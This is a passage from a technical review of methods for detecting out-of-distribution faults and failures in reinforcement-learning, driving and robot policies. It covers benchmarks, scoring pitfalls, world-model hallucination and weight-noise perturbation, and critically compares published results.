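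Four kinds of model predicted the next sensor readings from earlier ones, and the size of the prediction error was used as the score. Averaged over the four, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the simulator, and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Changed dynamics usually did more harm. On the lander, the policy's reward fell from its normal 214 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with changed dynamics. A faulty sensor can produce a sudden jump in the readings, while slightly stronger gravity changes each step only a little and does its damage over many steps.

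Slow sensor drift was also hard to detect from one-step predictions, and predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped considerably. The same change made sensor shutdown harder to detect, so a test with only one of these faults would favour a particular prediction length.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. For acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, Danesh and Fern report an average AUROC of 1.00 for their main method over the four sensor faults with one-step predictions, which is inconsistent with the much lower drift scores they describe. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the results. When they added Gaussian noise to the lander's sensors in the same benchmark, their policy's reward was −129, compared with 186 in the original. They also described the benchmark as containing only sensor noise, although half its faults change the dynamics, and tested their own detector on only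 the sensor faults.

Haider and colleagues' benchmark introduces five faults into simulations of cartpole, a running robot and two robot arms. The faults change body mass, apply an external force, or multiply, offset or add noise to the commands. Minor faults change a quantity by about 1%, and severe ones change it by up to 100%. The researchers' detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), consists of five neural networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and command. It draws 200 predictions from each network and uses the error of the closest one as its score.

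On severe faults, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96. A good policy can hide a fault. In cartpole, the policy corrected for severe faults so well that its reward fell by only 2%, and the pole and cart stayed in familiar positions. The six detectors that used only the states scored between 0.39 and 0.55. PEDM scored 0.96 because it also used the commands, which no longer had their usual effects.

The spread of PEDM's predictions can give an earlier warning than their error because it can be computed before the outcome is known, but in this test it was a much weaker signal and often gave no warning. Using the spread as the score gave an AUROC of 0.49 on cartpole and 0.48 on one of the arms, no better than chance. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar, confident and wrong predictions, the same weakness that Yu and colleagues found in their driving model.

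On minor faults, PEDM scored 0.47 to 0.58. Haider and colleagues accept these scores because the faults hardly changed the policy's reward. That is reasonable if the goal is to prevent failures, but an engineer looking for early wear would still want to know about these faults.

### Noise that lasts

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier benchmarks either drew noise independently at each step or made a fixed change such as different gravity. Real disturbances often persist and are correlated over time, as when dust on a camera lens causes a series of related errors.

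In one set of tests, researchers added noise either to the sensor readings or to the simulator's state before each step, which changes the dynamics. The noise is present from the start, and the policy learns to cope with it during training. At the onset of the anomaly, only the noise's correlation over time changes. In one version, the noise becomes autocorrelated with a coefficient $\phi$ of 0.95. In another, each value depends on the value two steps back. The researchers also ran a test on pure noise with no robot.

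A short calculation shows why such faults are hard to detect one step at a time. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and neighbouring values have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{SD}(e_{t+1}-e_t)=s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The difference between consecutive noise values has a standard deviation of $1.41s$ for independent noise and $0.32s$ for $\rho=0.95$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The fault therefore makes the readings smoother. In the two-step version, where each noise value depends on the one two steps earlier, neighbouring values remain uncorrelated. If the noise is Gaussian and its overall strength stays the same, pairs of consecutive noise values have the same distribution before and after the onset, so a detector that compares only consecutive values of pure noise can't find the fault. A coefficient of 0.95 makes the noise 3.2 times as strong unless the engineer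 scales down its fresh random part. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the strength stayed constant, but their formulas do not include this scaling.

PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51 on pure noise, 0.59 with noise in the readings and 0.57 with noise in the state. On noisy readings from a robot arm, it scored 0.81 to 0.87 with the one-step version of the noise and 0.50 to 0.51 with the two-step version. Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER, a detector that calculates statistics over the last ten time steps, including autocorrelation, and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate those statistics from the rest. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two kinds of pure noise, and 0.71 to 0.99 on noisy readings from cartpole and acrobot. It scored 0.51 to 0.70 with noise in the robot arm's state.

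These figures are two-sided, meaning that the researchers report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A detector that gives faulty steps lower scores than clean ones therefore counts as successful, and no result can be below 0.5. This may explain why DEXTER scored higher on Haider and colleagues' minor cartpole faults (0.72 to 0.76) than on their severe ones (0.55 to 0.71). In their experiments, a detector based on the same kind of random splits had an AUROC of 0.23 on minor cartpole faults, which would become 0.77 under two-sided reporting. Its scores were high at the start of each episode, before the fault's onset, because the cart was still moving into a stable position and such movements are rare in the training data. DEXTER may likewise have responded to the stage of the episode rather than to the 1% change.

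### World-model errors during normal work

Normal activity can also raise a world model's error, as one experiment by Domberg and Schildbach shows. They trained agents with DreamerV3 and kept each agent's world model running after training. At every step, the model predicted the next 16 steps, and they later measured the average absolute difference between the predictions and what happened.

In one task, a robot arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. At step 480, the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so that the joint turned further for a given command. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had already peaked at around 1.5 during the first 100 steps, before the fault, while the arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would therefore have raised a false alarm.

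They also trained an agent to land the simulated lunar lander from camera images alone, then applied a force that pushed the craft up and to the right. The predicted images showed it continuing to descend, so the difference between the predicted and real images showed where the craft had moved. Over the next steps, the predictions caught up as the model received new images. Eventually the craft drifted so far right that it disappeared from the predicted images. The researchers illustrate this with one run and give no threshold or AUROC for it, so an engineer can't tell from it how often such a detector would catch a push or raise a false alarm.

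Another test used a simulated and a real quadcopter. In simulation, the prediction error was below 0.25 in normal flight and above 0.5 when a sudden force hit the quadcopter. The researchers then hit the real quadcopter with a broomstick. Its error fluctuated more in normal flight than in simulation, but the blow still caused a clear peak. In some of their other experiments, the average error did not rise above the noise, although predictions for individual sensors were often wrong. An engineer may therefore need to monitor sensors or groups of sensors separately.

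### Comparing scores at the same time step

In OOD-RL-Bench (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues account for the effect of an episode's stage with matched-time scoring, which compares a detector's scores after the onset of a fault with its scores from a clean run at the same time steps. Suppose a detector's clean scores are 1 and 2 before the onset, then 3 and 4 after it because the lander is closer to the ground. If a fault has no effect on the detector, the faulty run also scores 3 and 4 after the onset. Comparing these with the earlier scores gives an AUROC of 1, even though the detector has not responded to the fault. Matched-time scoring compares them with the clean scores of 3 and 4 instead, and correctly gives 0.5.

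The correction lowered the average AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, from 0.901 to 0.539. On clean runs with no fault, treating the later steps as faulty had given this detector an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM's average fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. However, after a live fault, the two landers may be in quite different places even at matched times, so the score also reflects the fault's later consequences.

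The experiment used a simulated lunar lander with eight state values (position, speed, tilt, rotation and contact of each leg) and four commands (no engine, left, main or right). The same trained policy controlled the lander in every rollout. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 clean rollouts, then tested them on 20 rollouts for each of nine faults. Rollouts lasted up to 500 steps, and every fault began at step 166.

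Besides PEDM and the trajectory detector, they tested six others:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a value lies from the clean average, allowing for the normal spread and correlations.
- Kernel density estimation measures how much clean data lies near a value.
- The time-series detector calculates statistics over a moving window.
- The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs its input, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.
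- Ensemble disagreement comes from models that predict the next state.
- The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations over time.

PEDM had the best average AUROC, followed by the time-series detector (0.839) and kernel density (0.730). The other five detectors scored between 0.495 and 0.720. The table gives the best detector for each fault. The false-positive rate is measured at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps. The alarm delay uses a different threshold, set in advance from clean data. A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means there was no alarm before the end.

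| Fault | Method | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Alarm delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in readings | Stored | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Stored | Time-series | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Stored | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more spread out | Stored | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
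| Delayed readings | Stored | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Actuator stuck on one command | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Larger state changes at every step | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Larger state changes, phased in over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Larger state changes only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

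Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a real state from up to ten steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. Only its relation to the commands and neighbouring readings is wrong. The researchers added the delay to finished recordings, so the policy never flew using delayed readings. A delay during flight would probably make the policy correct too late and too strongly, which should be easier to detect.

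The fault that depends on the main engine has a different difficulty. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose the engine fires in a share $q$ of those steps, and a detector scores each of them above every clean step but can't distinguish the rest from clean ones. Its AUROC would be

$$q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12(1+q).$$

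If the engine fired 27% of the time, this otherwise perfect detector would score about 0.64, the same as PEDM. The limit could be higher, because the fault may lead the lander into unfamiliar states even while the engine is off. Labelling each altered step would show how much of the low score comes from the detector and how much from the current labels.

PEDM's results also show that a detector with a good AUROC can raise alarms late. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, so a single unusual clean step could set it very high. When every state change was larger, PEDM took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27 with only a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899. Haider and colleagues had already had the same problem with the running robot, whose longer episodes gave the maximum more chances to be extreme. A short delay can also be misleading.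 CUSUM was the quickest on the main-engine fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

The ranking of faults by difficulty depends on the severities the engineer chooses. One fault multiplies the state change at every step by $1+1.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the severity. PEDM detected this fault with an AUROC of 0.608 at $\sigma=0.1$, 0.826 at 0.4 and 0.927 at 0.8. At $\sigma=0.1$, this constant change in the dynamics was harder to detect than the delayed readings in the table.

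Mittag and colleagues note that all their results come from one simulator and one policy. Under a more cautious policy, the same fault might lead to different states, which could change the ranking of the detectors. Every fault also begins after the same number of steps, which narrows the test further. Danesh and Fern chose random onsets, as did Haider and colleagues. Combining random onsets with matched-time scoring would test a detector at more stages of the flight without raising its score for responding to the stage itself.

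## Can visual simulators and learned world models supply unfamiliar scenes?

A policy that works from camera images can fail even when the physics and the sensors are normal, because the scene looks different from its training images. Engineers can make such scenes with a rendered simulator, which draws each image from a stored description of the scene, or with a learned world model, which predicts the images directly. Of the two, only the rendered simulator keeps an exact record of what happened in each run.

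### Rendered scenes with a known state

A visual simulator stores the position, shape and material of every object, along with the lights, weather and camera. It computes the physics from this description and then draws the image. An engineer who darkens the sky or moves the camera therefore changes only the sensor model $O$. The car is still at the same point on the same road, and the log still contains its exact distance from the edge. Moving objects changes the starting state, and can also change the correct action if an object now blocks the way. Rain drawn as falling particles does not make the road slippery unless the engineer also reduces the tyre grip.

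An engineer can know the true state without knowing which action was correct. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that the best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and so is the size of deviation that should count as an error. They judged driving networks by outcomes instead. Their simulator recorded every contact between the car and anything other than the road as a collision or a departure from the road, then returned the car to a safe position so the run could continue.

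### The cost of searching for combinations

With only six kinds of change and five settings for each, testing every combination would take almost 11 days at one minute per run. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of settings from different kinds of change. But any three kinds have 125 combinations of settings, and 25 runs can include at most 25 of them. At least four fifths of the three-way combinations would go untested, and the runs would miss any failure that occurs only in one of those.

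A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Stocco and Calzana describe AsFault, a 2019 tool that builds virtual roads, then alters and recombines their segments to find roads on which the car leaves its lane as often as possible. Such searches need many runs. A search with 100 rounds of 50 scenes takes about a week at two minutes per run.

The results of a search for failures prove that certain failures exist, but they don't show how often the policy would fail in ordinary use, because the search looked for failures on purpose. They are also a poor test of false alarms, because that test needs unfamiliar scenes that the policy handles well, and the search discards most of those.

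### SelfOracle: weather and darkness in a driving simulator

Stocco and Calzana ran an early large test of this kind for a detector called SelfOracle. They trained three steering networks, including DAVE-2, until each could drive several laps of three virtual tracks in normal conditions without crashing. They then added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined the cycle with one kind of weather. Including normal conditions for comparison, this made eight conditions and 72 simulations of two laps each. The simulations produced 765 labelled collisions and departures from the road.

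They varied each effect continuously to cover many severities efficiently. Rain, for instance, rose from 100 to 10,000 particles a second and back in a 60-second loop, so the car drove the same stretch of road in different weather.

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder trained on normal frames and does not examine the steering network. Its score is the reconstruction error, averaged over several recent frames so that a single odd frame does not raise an alarm. The researchers set the threshold using a curve fitted to normal scores, as Grewal and colleagues later did, so that only 5% of normal scores should exceed it, or 1% in a stricter version.

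An alarm counted as correct if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before a crash or departure, early enough for a driver to react. The labelling rules left 526 such windows. The table gives the results for the best type of autoencoder under each threshold.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Windows caught before a failure | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
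|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77% detection rate, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. Even 4.6% understates the burden on a driver, because only 28% of the alarms at that threshold in the changed conditions came before a failure. Some of the others correctly warned of unfamiliar weather.

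Another version of SelfOracle used a recurrent network that predicted each frame from earlier ones. It had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the autoencoder's 0.924, but caught only 10% of the windows at the 5% threshold.

The gradual changes in weather also make the detector's early warnings hard to interpret. Its performance hardly fell when the researchers asked for a warning six seconds ahead. They suggest this is partly because the effects were designed to grow smoothly, so the frames looked abnormal long before each crash. A sudden bank of fog would give less notice, so repeating the test with abrupt changes would show how much of the warning time depended on the slow build-up.

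### Camera, layout and wording changes are not equally severe

More recent tests use robot policies that follow written instructions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolVLA, a policy with 550 million parameters, on ten long household tasks in a simulator. Variations of these tasks came from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects.

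The policy succeeded in 79% of runs with no changes, 64% with a changed layout, 34% with a moved camera and 6% with a changed instruction. *VLA-Scope* reports a similar gap between camera and layout changes. Moving the camera probably does more harm because it changes how every point in the image maps to a place in the room, which a new layout does not.

The 6% figure applies to one policy and one set of rewritten instructions, and changes of wording may be less harmful in other cases. Generating equal numbers of camera, layout and wording changes does not make the three tests equally hard, so an engineer should measure the success rate for each before averaging a detector's scores over them.

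Römer and colleagues left the wording changes out of their failure-detection test because so few of those runs succeeded. With 30 runs per task and a 6% success rate, the ten tasks would give about 18 successes in total, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. The other six kinds of change gave 1,800 test runs.

### Detecting failures from disagreement between policies

SmolVLA generates its movements by flow matching. It starts from random noise and gradually changes it into a sequence of robot actions. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next change. Römer and colleagues trained a second copy of the policy and compared the two copies' velocities, which is ensemble disagreement with two members.

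They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the weighted difference between the velocities equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,E\big[\|u_s^1(x_s)-u_s^2(x_s)\|^2\big]\,ds.$$

Here $p^1$ and $p^2$ are the two copies' distributions over actions, $u_s^1$ and $u_s^2$ are their velocities, and $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions). The average is over partly finished actions $x_s$ generated by the first copy. The factor $s/(1-s)$ is 0.25 at $s=0.2$ and 4 at $s=0.8$, so the same difference in velocity counts 16 times as much at the later point. The detector approximates the integral with a sum over a few steps.

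For each task, the researchers took the highest score from each of 20 successful runs without any change and set the threshold so that about 90% of these maxima fell below it. About 10% of similar successful runs should therefore trigger a false alarm. The table compares their velocity detector with logpZO, an earlier method that measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal representation of its observations is.

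| Change | Policy success | Failures caught, velocity | Successes flagged, velocity | Successes flagged, logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 34% | 90% | 46% | 68% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% | 34% | 69% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 91% | 35% | 51% |
| Background | 55% | 94% | 40% | 67% |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% | 34% | 73% |
| Object layout | 64% | 86% | 23% | 50% |

The logpZO detector caught 98% to 100% of the failures under every kind of change, but it did so by raising an alarm in most runs. It flagged successful runs most often under changed lighting, which was one of the milder changes for the policy.

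The velocity detector averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on these runs, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method, which measures how much the policy's sampled actions vary. It did no better than that method under camera changes (0.72 against 0.73). It also flagged 34% of successful runs on average, over three times the intended 10%. SelfOracle had the same problem on a smaller scale. A threshold set on clean runs does not keep its false-alarm rate once the scene changes, so engineers need successful runs in changed scenes to measure the real rate.

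Römer and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on three tasks with new objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. Of 152 runs, 85 succeeded. The velocity detector caught 60% of the failures and flagged 13% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73, only slightly above logpZO's 0.70. Its correct alarms also came much later on average than logpZO's. When the task was to put a toy brick in a drawer, it caught only 30% of the failures, so its advantage in simulation doesn't justify using it alone.

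### SAFECAST: adding distractors and rewording instructions

Changed scenes can also serve as training data for a failure detector. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing detector called SAFE, a small network that uses a robot policy's internal activations to predict whether a run will fail. SAFE learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, and another set of runs determines its alarm threshold at each time step.

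Rajaprakash and colleagues expanded both sets with runs under slightly changed conditions. In simulation, they added objects that the instruction did not mention and that did not block the robot's normal path. Separately, they had a chatbot reword each instruction in three ways without changing its meaning. They ran the policy again from the start in each changed condition instead of editing the recordings. To avoid near-duplicates in the training data, they rejected a run if the robot's hand followed almost the same path as in a run they had already accepted.

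They tested the detectors on LIBERO-Plus and on a real robot arm, using the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over nine alarm thresholds and 30 random seeds.

| Test | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

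SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four tests, but the first column matters for interpreting the gains. A detector that flags every run catches every failure, and the share of its alarms that are correct equals the share $p$ of runs that fail. Its F1 is therefore $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.73 when 58% of runs fail. On the real robot with π0, SAFECAST's F1 was below 0.73 at every threshold tested. Balanced accuracy would have been more informative here because flagging every run always scores 0.5, however common failures are.

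The paper also reports values labelled ROC-AUC, such as 0.447 for SAFECAST with simulated π0. These measure only the area covered by the tested thresholds, starting from zero, so they are not comparable with ordinary AUROC, and a value below 0.5 does not mean the detector was worse than chance.

More variety did not always help. With OpenVLA, adding reworded instructions to the extra objects raised the peak F1 from 0.922 to 0.959. With π0, the combination also had the highest peak F1, but the area under its curve across the tested thresholds was 0.282, compared with 0.469 for extra objects alone. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added other kinds of change, including new lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with the original two. They acknowledge that it may fail on changes unlike those they generated.

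In another of their experiments, they told π0 not to do the original task and reversed the simulator's test of success to match. The success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%. Under the original test, the simulator would have counted a robot that ignored the word "not" as successful. A known state is therefore useful only if the engineer updates the definition of success when a new instruction changes the correct outcome.

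### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

Building a rendered simulator takes a lot of work because someone has to model every object, material and movement. A world model learns from recordings instead. To test a policy, the engineer gives it a starting image, passes its chosen action to the world model, returns the predicted image to the policy, and repeats. The predicted images are the test data here, whereas the section on altered simulators described using a world model's prediction errors as a warning.

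A world model is least reliable outside its own training data, which is where an engineer looking for unfamiliar scenes would most like to use it. If a car leaves the road in a predicted video, the cause may be the policy's steering or a bend that the world model generated in the wrong place. With a rendered simulator, the engineer could find the cause by checking the car's true position, but a world model has no separate record of the road, so its predicted images have no guaranteed ground truth.

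Even a modest share of false predictions can distort the results. Suppose a policy fails in a share $f$ of correctly predicted runs and a share $g$ of falsely predicted ones, and that a share $h$ of all runs is false. The measured failure rate is

$$(1-h)f+hg.$$

If $f$ is 10%, $g$ is 60% and $h$ is 20%, the measured rate is 20%, twice the true rate. The measured rate can also be too low, if the world model turns difficult scenes into familiar ones that the policy handles easily.

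### How world models produce false scenes

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call predictions hallucinations when they look plausible but differ from what would really happen. To study them, they assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. The dataset records every command and reward, and each task comes with a working simulator, so researchers can collect new runs and check what an action actually does. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

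They found three kinds of hallucination:

- The model may misrepresent the scene before predicting anything. Given a new maze, it could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. A driving model with this fault might turn an unfamiliar junction into an ordinary bend, and the engineer would then be testing the policy on a familiar road.
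- The model may ignore the commands. Its video looks realistic, but steering left and steering right lead to nearly the same future.
- A long prediction may drift into impossible events. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang expose the second kind by shuffling the commands among different runs and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If the error hardly changes, the model isn't using the commands. This is a useful minimum test, but passing it doesn't show that the model responds correctly, because a model that turned the car twice as far as it should would also do worse with shuffled commands.

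### Can the model's own signals identify false predictions?

Hansen and Wang also developed three warning scores that need no labels and no further training. The first uses the model's compressed code for each image. The model turns its predicted code $\hat z$ into an image, compresses that image again, and measures how much the code has changed:

$$u_r=\|\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\|.$$

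The second score measures how much the predicted image still changes in the later steps of generation. The third measures how much predictions vary when they start from different random noise but have the same past and command.

Fast scenes raise all three scores even when the predictions are good, so the researchers divide each score by the normal amount of movement in the scene. A fast game with a score of 0.2 and movement of 0.5 gets 0.4. A slow task with a score of 0.1 and movement of 0.1 gets 1.0, so it now ranks as more suspicious than the game.

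Higher scores were associated with larger prediction errors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. In four tasks that the researchers mapped in detail, the first score was highest in positions that the training data rarely included, especially near the edge of the visited area. This supports their view that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. However, the 9,000 sequences came from the training tasks, so they provide less evidence about entirely new kinds of scenes.

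The scores can also mislead because they compare the model with itself rather than with the world. If the model has already replaced a new maze with a familiar one, the familiar maze may pass through the first test almost unchanged. An engineer can catch this error by comparing the model's version of the starting image with the original. The third score can also be high for a good prediction, for instance when an opponent's next move is random. If a model consistently ignores commands, its repeated predictions may agree closely and still be wrong, much like the ensemble members' predictions in the steering experiment by Yu and colleagues.

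Another problem with discarding every high-scoring run is that it would remove many of the unfamiliar scenes the engineer wanted, because high scores are most common where training data is scarce. It is better to use the scores to choose which generated runs to check. To check a run, the engineer can start a real system or a trusted simulator from the same state, send the same commands and compare the outcomes. Without this comparison, the engineer can't tell whether a realistic video of a rare scene shows what would actually happen.

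### Adding data where the world model is weak

Hansen and Wang tried two remedies. The first was to sample the existing data so that each task, rather than each frame, appeared equally often during training, because the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the data and the 20 with the fewest supplied only 0.7%. This lowered all three warning scores and made the predicted videos more accurate.

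The second remedy was to collect new data. The world model predicted the results of several action sequences, and the researchers ran the one with the highest warning score in the actual simulator. Each prediction covered 32 steps, and the researchers chose a new sequence every 16 steps. With as few as 50 new runs, the model adapted to unseen tasks, and the results came close to those from human-collected data.

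This second remedy only partly helps with rare or dangerous scenes. Hansen and Wang could collect 50 runs because they had a working simulator for every task, but an engineer who wants a world model to generate motorway pile-ups can't safely record 50 of them first.

A world model is more useful when its training data is broader than that of the policy under test. Suppose the world model was trained on thousands of clumsy drivers who drifted towards the kerb and recovered, while the lane-keeping network was trained only on careful ones. A car close to the kerb is then outside the network's training distribution but within the world model's. Engineers can generate many such scenes with some confidence in the predictions and check a sample of them on a closed track.

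## What does noise in a trained model's weights do to its outputs?

Adding random noise to a trained model's weights gives a perturbed copy, which has the same design as the original but responds differently to its inputs. If $\theta$ is the list of the original weights, the copy's weights are

$$\theta'=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon.$$

Each entry of $\varepsilon$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. An engineer can let the noisy copy drive a car or generate images, and record what it does. Whether the recordings are out-of-distribution depends on how far the noise moves the copy's outputs and in which direction, neither of which the engineer controls directly.

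### Making a perturbed copy

1. Copy the trained weights and leave the original model unchanged.
2. Draw the noise $\varepsilon$ from a recorded random seed.
3. Multiply the noise in each layer by that layer's scale and add it to the copy's weights.
4. Run the original and the copy on the same familiar inputs, then run the copy on its task.
5. Measure how much the outputs and the task score have changed.
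6. Discard broken copies, such as those that return invalid numbers or give every input the same answer.

Each noisy copy can be recreated from the original weights, the random seed and the noise scale, so a thousand copies need hardly more storage than one model. The noise should stay fixed for a whole rollout, because a car will mostly jitter if its model's weights change at every time step. With fixed noise, the car makes the same mistake each time it reaches the same kind of bend.

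Discarding noise-perturbed copies of the model needs a rule written in advance, because it changes which behaviour ends up in the data. If the engineer discards every copy that leaves the road, the data will contain no departures from the road. It also helps to report the share of copies discarded, since a generator that breaks 95% of its copies is very different from one that breaks 5%.

### Absolute, relative and multiplicative noise

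In the table, $W$ is the matrix of weights in one layer, $w$ is a single weight, and $E$ is a matrix of independent random draws.

| Noise | Perturbed weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $W+\sigma E$ | Every weight gets noise of the same typical size |
| Relative to the layer | $W+r\,\mathrm{RMS}(W)\,E$ | Every layer changes by the same proportion |
| Multiplicative, per weight | $w(1+r\varepsilon)$ | Large weights change most, and zeros stay zero |
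| Multiplicative, by matrix | $W(I+\alpha A)$ | The layer receives a mixed or stretched version of its usual inputs |

Absolute noise of 0.01 changes a layer with typical weights of 0.5 by 2%, but it is as large as the weights in a layer where they are around 0.01. It can also affect two networks differently even when they compute the same function. For example, the network $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ computes the same function with both weights at 1 as it does with $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. At $x=1$, where the output is 1, absolute noise of 0.01 gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.014 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Relative noise of 1% gives about 0.014 in both, which makes it the better default for comparing networks whose layers have different scales.

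### How far the outputs move

The total length of the noise grows with the number of weights. With $d$ weights, the average squared length is $\sigma^2d$, so

$$\|\sigma\varepsilon\|\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

For $\sigma=0.01$ and one million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 10. This length hardly varies between draws, so nearly all noisy copies are about the same distance from the original model.

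That distance is a poor guide to the change in behaviour, because the noise spreads over a million directions and most of them may have little effect on a given output. The useful quantity is $J(x)$, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each weight changes. For a single output and small noise,

$$f(x;\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx f(x;\theta)+\sigma\sum_iJ_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

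The draws are independent and each has variance 1, so their contributions to the variance add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x;\theta')]\approx\sigma^2\sum_iJ_i(x)^2=\sigma^2\|J(x)\|^2.$$

The model $f(x)=wx$ has one weight, and the gradient of its output with respect to that weight is $x$. With $\sigma=0.2$, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 at $x=1$ and 2 at $x=10$. The formula is exact here because the output is linear in the weight.

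This also shows why the spread among perturbed copies does not measure unfamiliarity. If all the training inputs were close to 10, the copies would disagree ten times as much on familiar inputs as on the unfamiliar input 1. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, and the formula depends on the training data only through the trained weights.

### How much the loss rises

The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Near a minimum it curves upwards like a bowl, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes that curvature. To second order,

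$$L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\sigma g^\top\varepsilon+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. At a minimum $g$ is zero, and elsewhere its term still averages to zero over many draws. In the last term, the products of different draws average to zero and the squares average to 1, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$E[L(\theta')]-L(\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

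The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, so small curvatures across many weights can add up to a large total. With $\sigma=0.01$, a million weights and an average curvature of 0.001, the expected increase is 0.05.

Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, calculated the same second-order expansion for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The predicted changes in error were close to zero for digits and varied much more for pictures of clothing. This fits the idea that training flattens the loss around familiar inputs. However, Singh and Mishra had first adjusted the noise in each weight to have little effect on digits, so the result isn't evidence about equal noise in every weight.

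The approximation fails when the noise moves the weights outside the region around the minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic. For example, the loss $L(w)=1-e^{-w^2/2}$ has its minimum at $w=0$ and never exceeds 1. For $\sigma=0.1$ the formula predicts an increase of 0.005, which is almost exactly right. For $\sigma=3$ it predicts 4.5, while the true average is 0.68. In real networks, strong noise also switches neurons on or off, which abruptly changes the gradient. Classification accuracy is also hard to approximate this way because it changes in jumps, and a noisy copy's confidence can drop a lot before any predicted label changes.

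The weights must also be near a minimum of the loss the engineer is measuring. A model trained on a mixture of tasks may not be at a minimum for any single task, in which case noise can lower the loss on that task.

### Is changing the weights the same as changing the input?

If every change in a model's weights had the same effect on its output as some change in the input, an engineer could test how the model handles unfamiliar data without creating that data. Running a perturbed copy on ordinary sunny frames would give the same outputs as running the original on unfamiliar frames. For a single linear layer, we can work out exactly when this holds.

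Let the noise change the weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta$. The task is to find a change $\delta$ in the input that gives the original layer the same output:

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+\Delta)x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W\delta=\Delta x.$$

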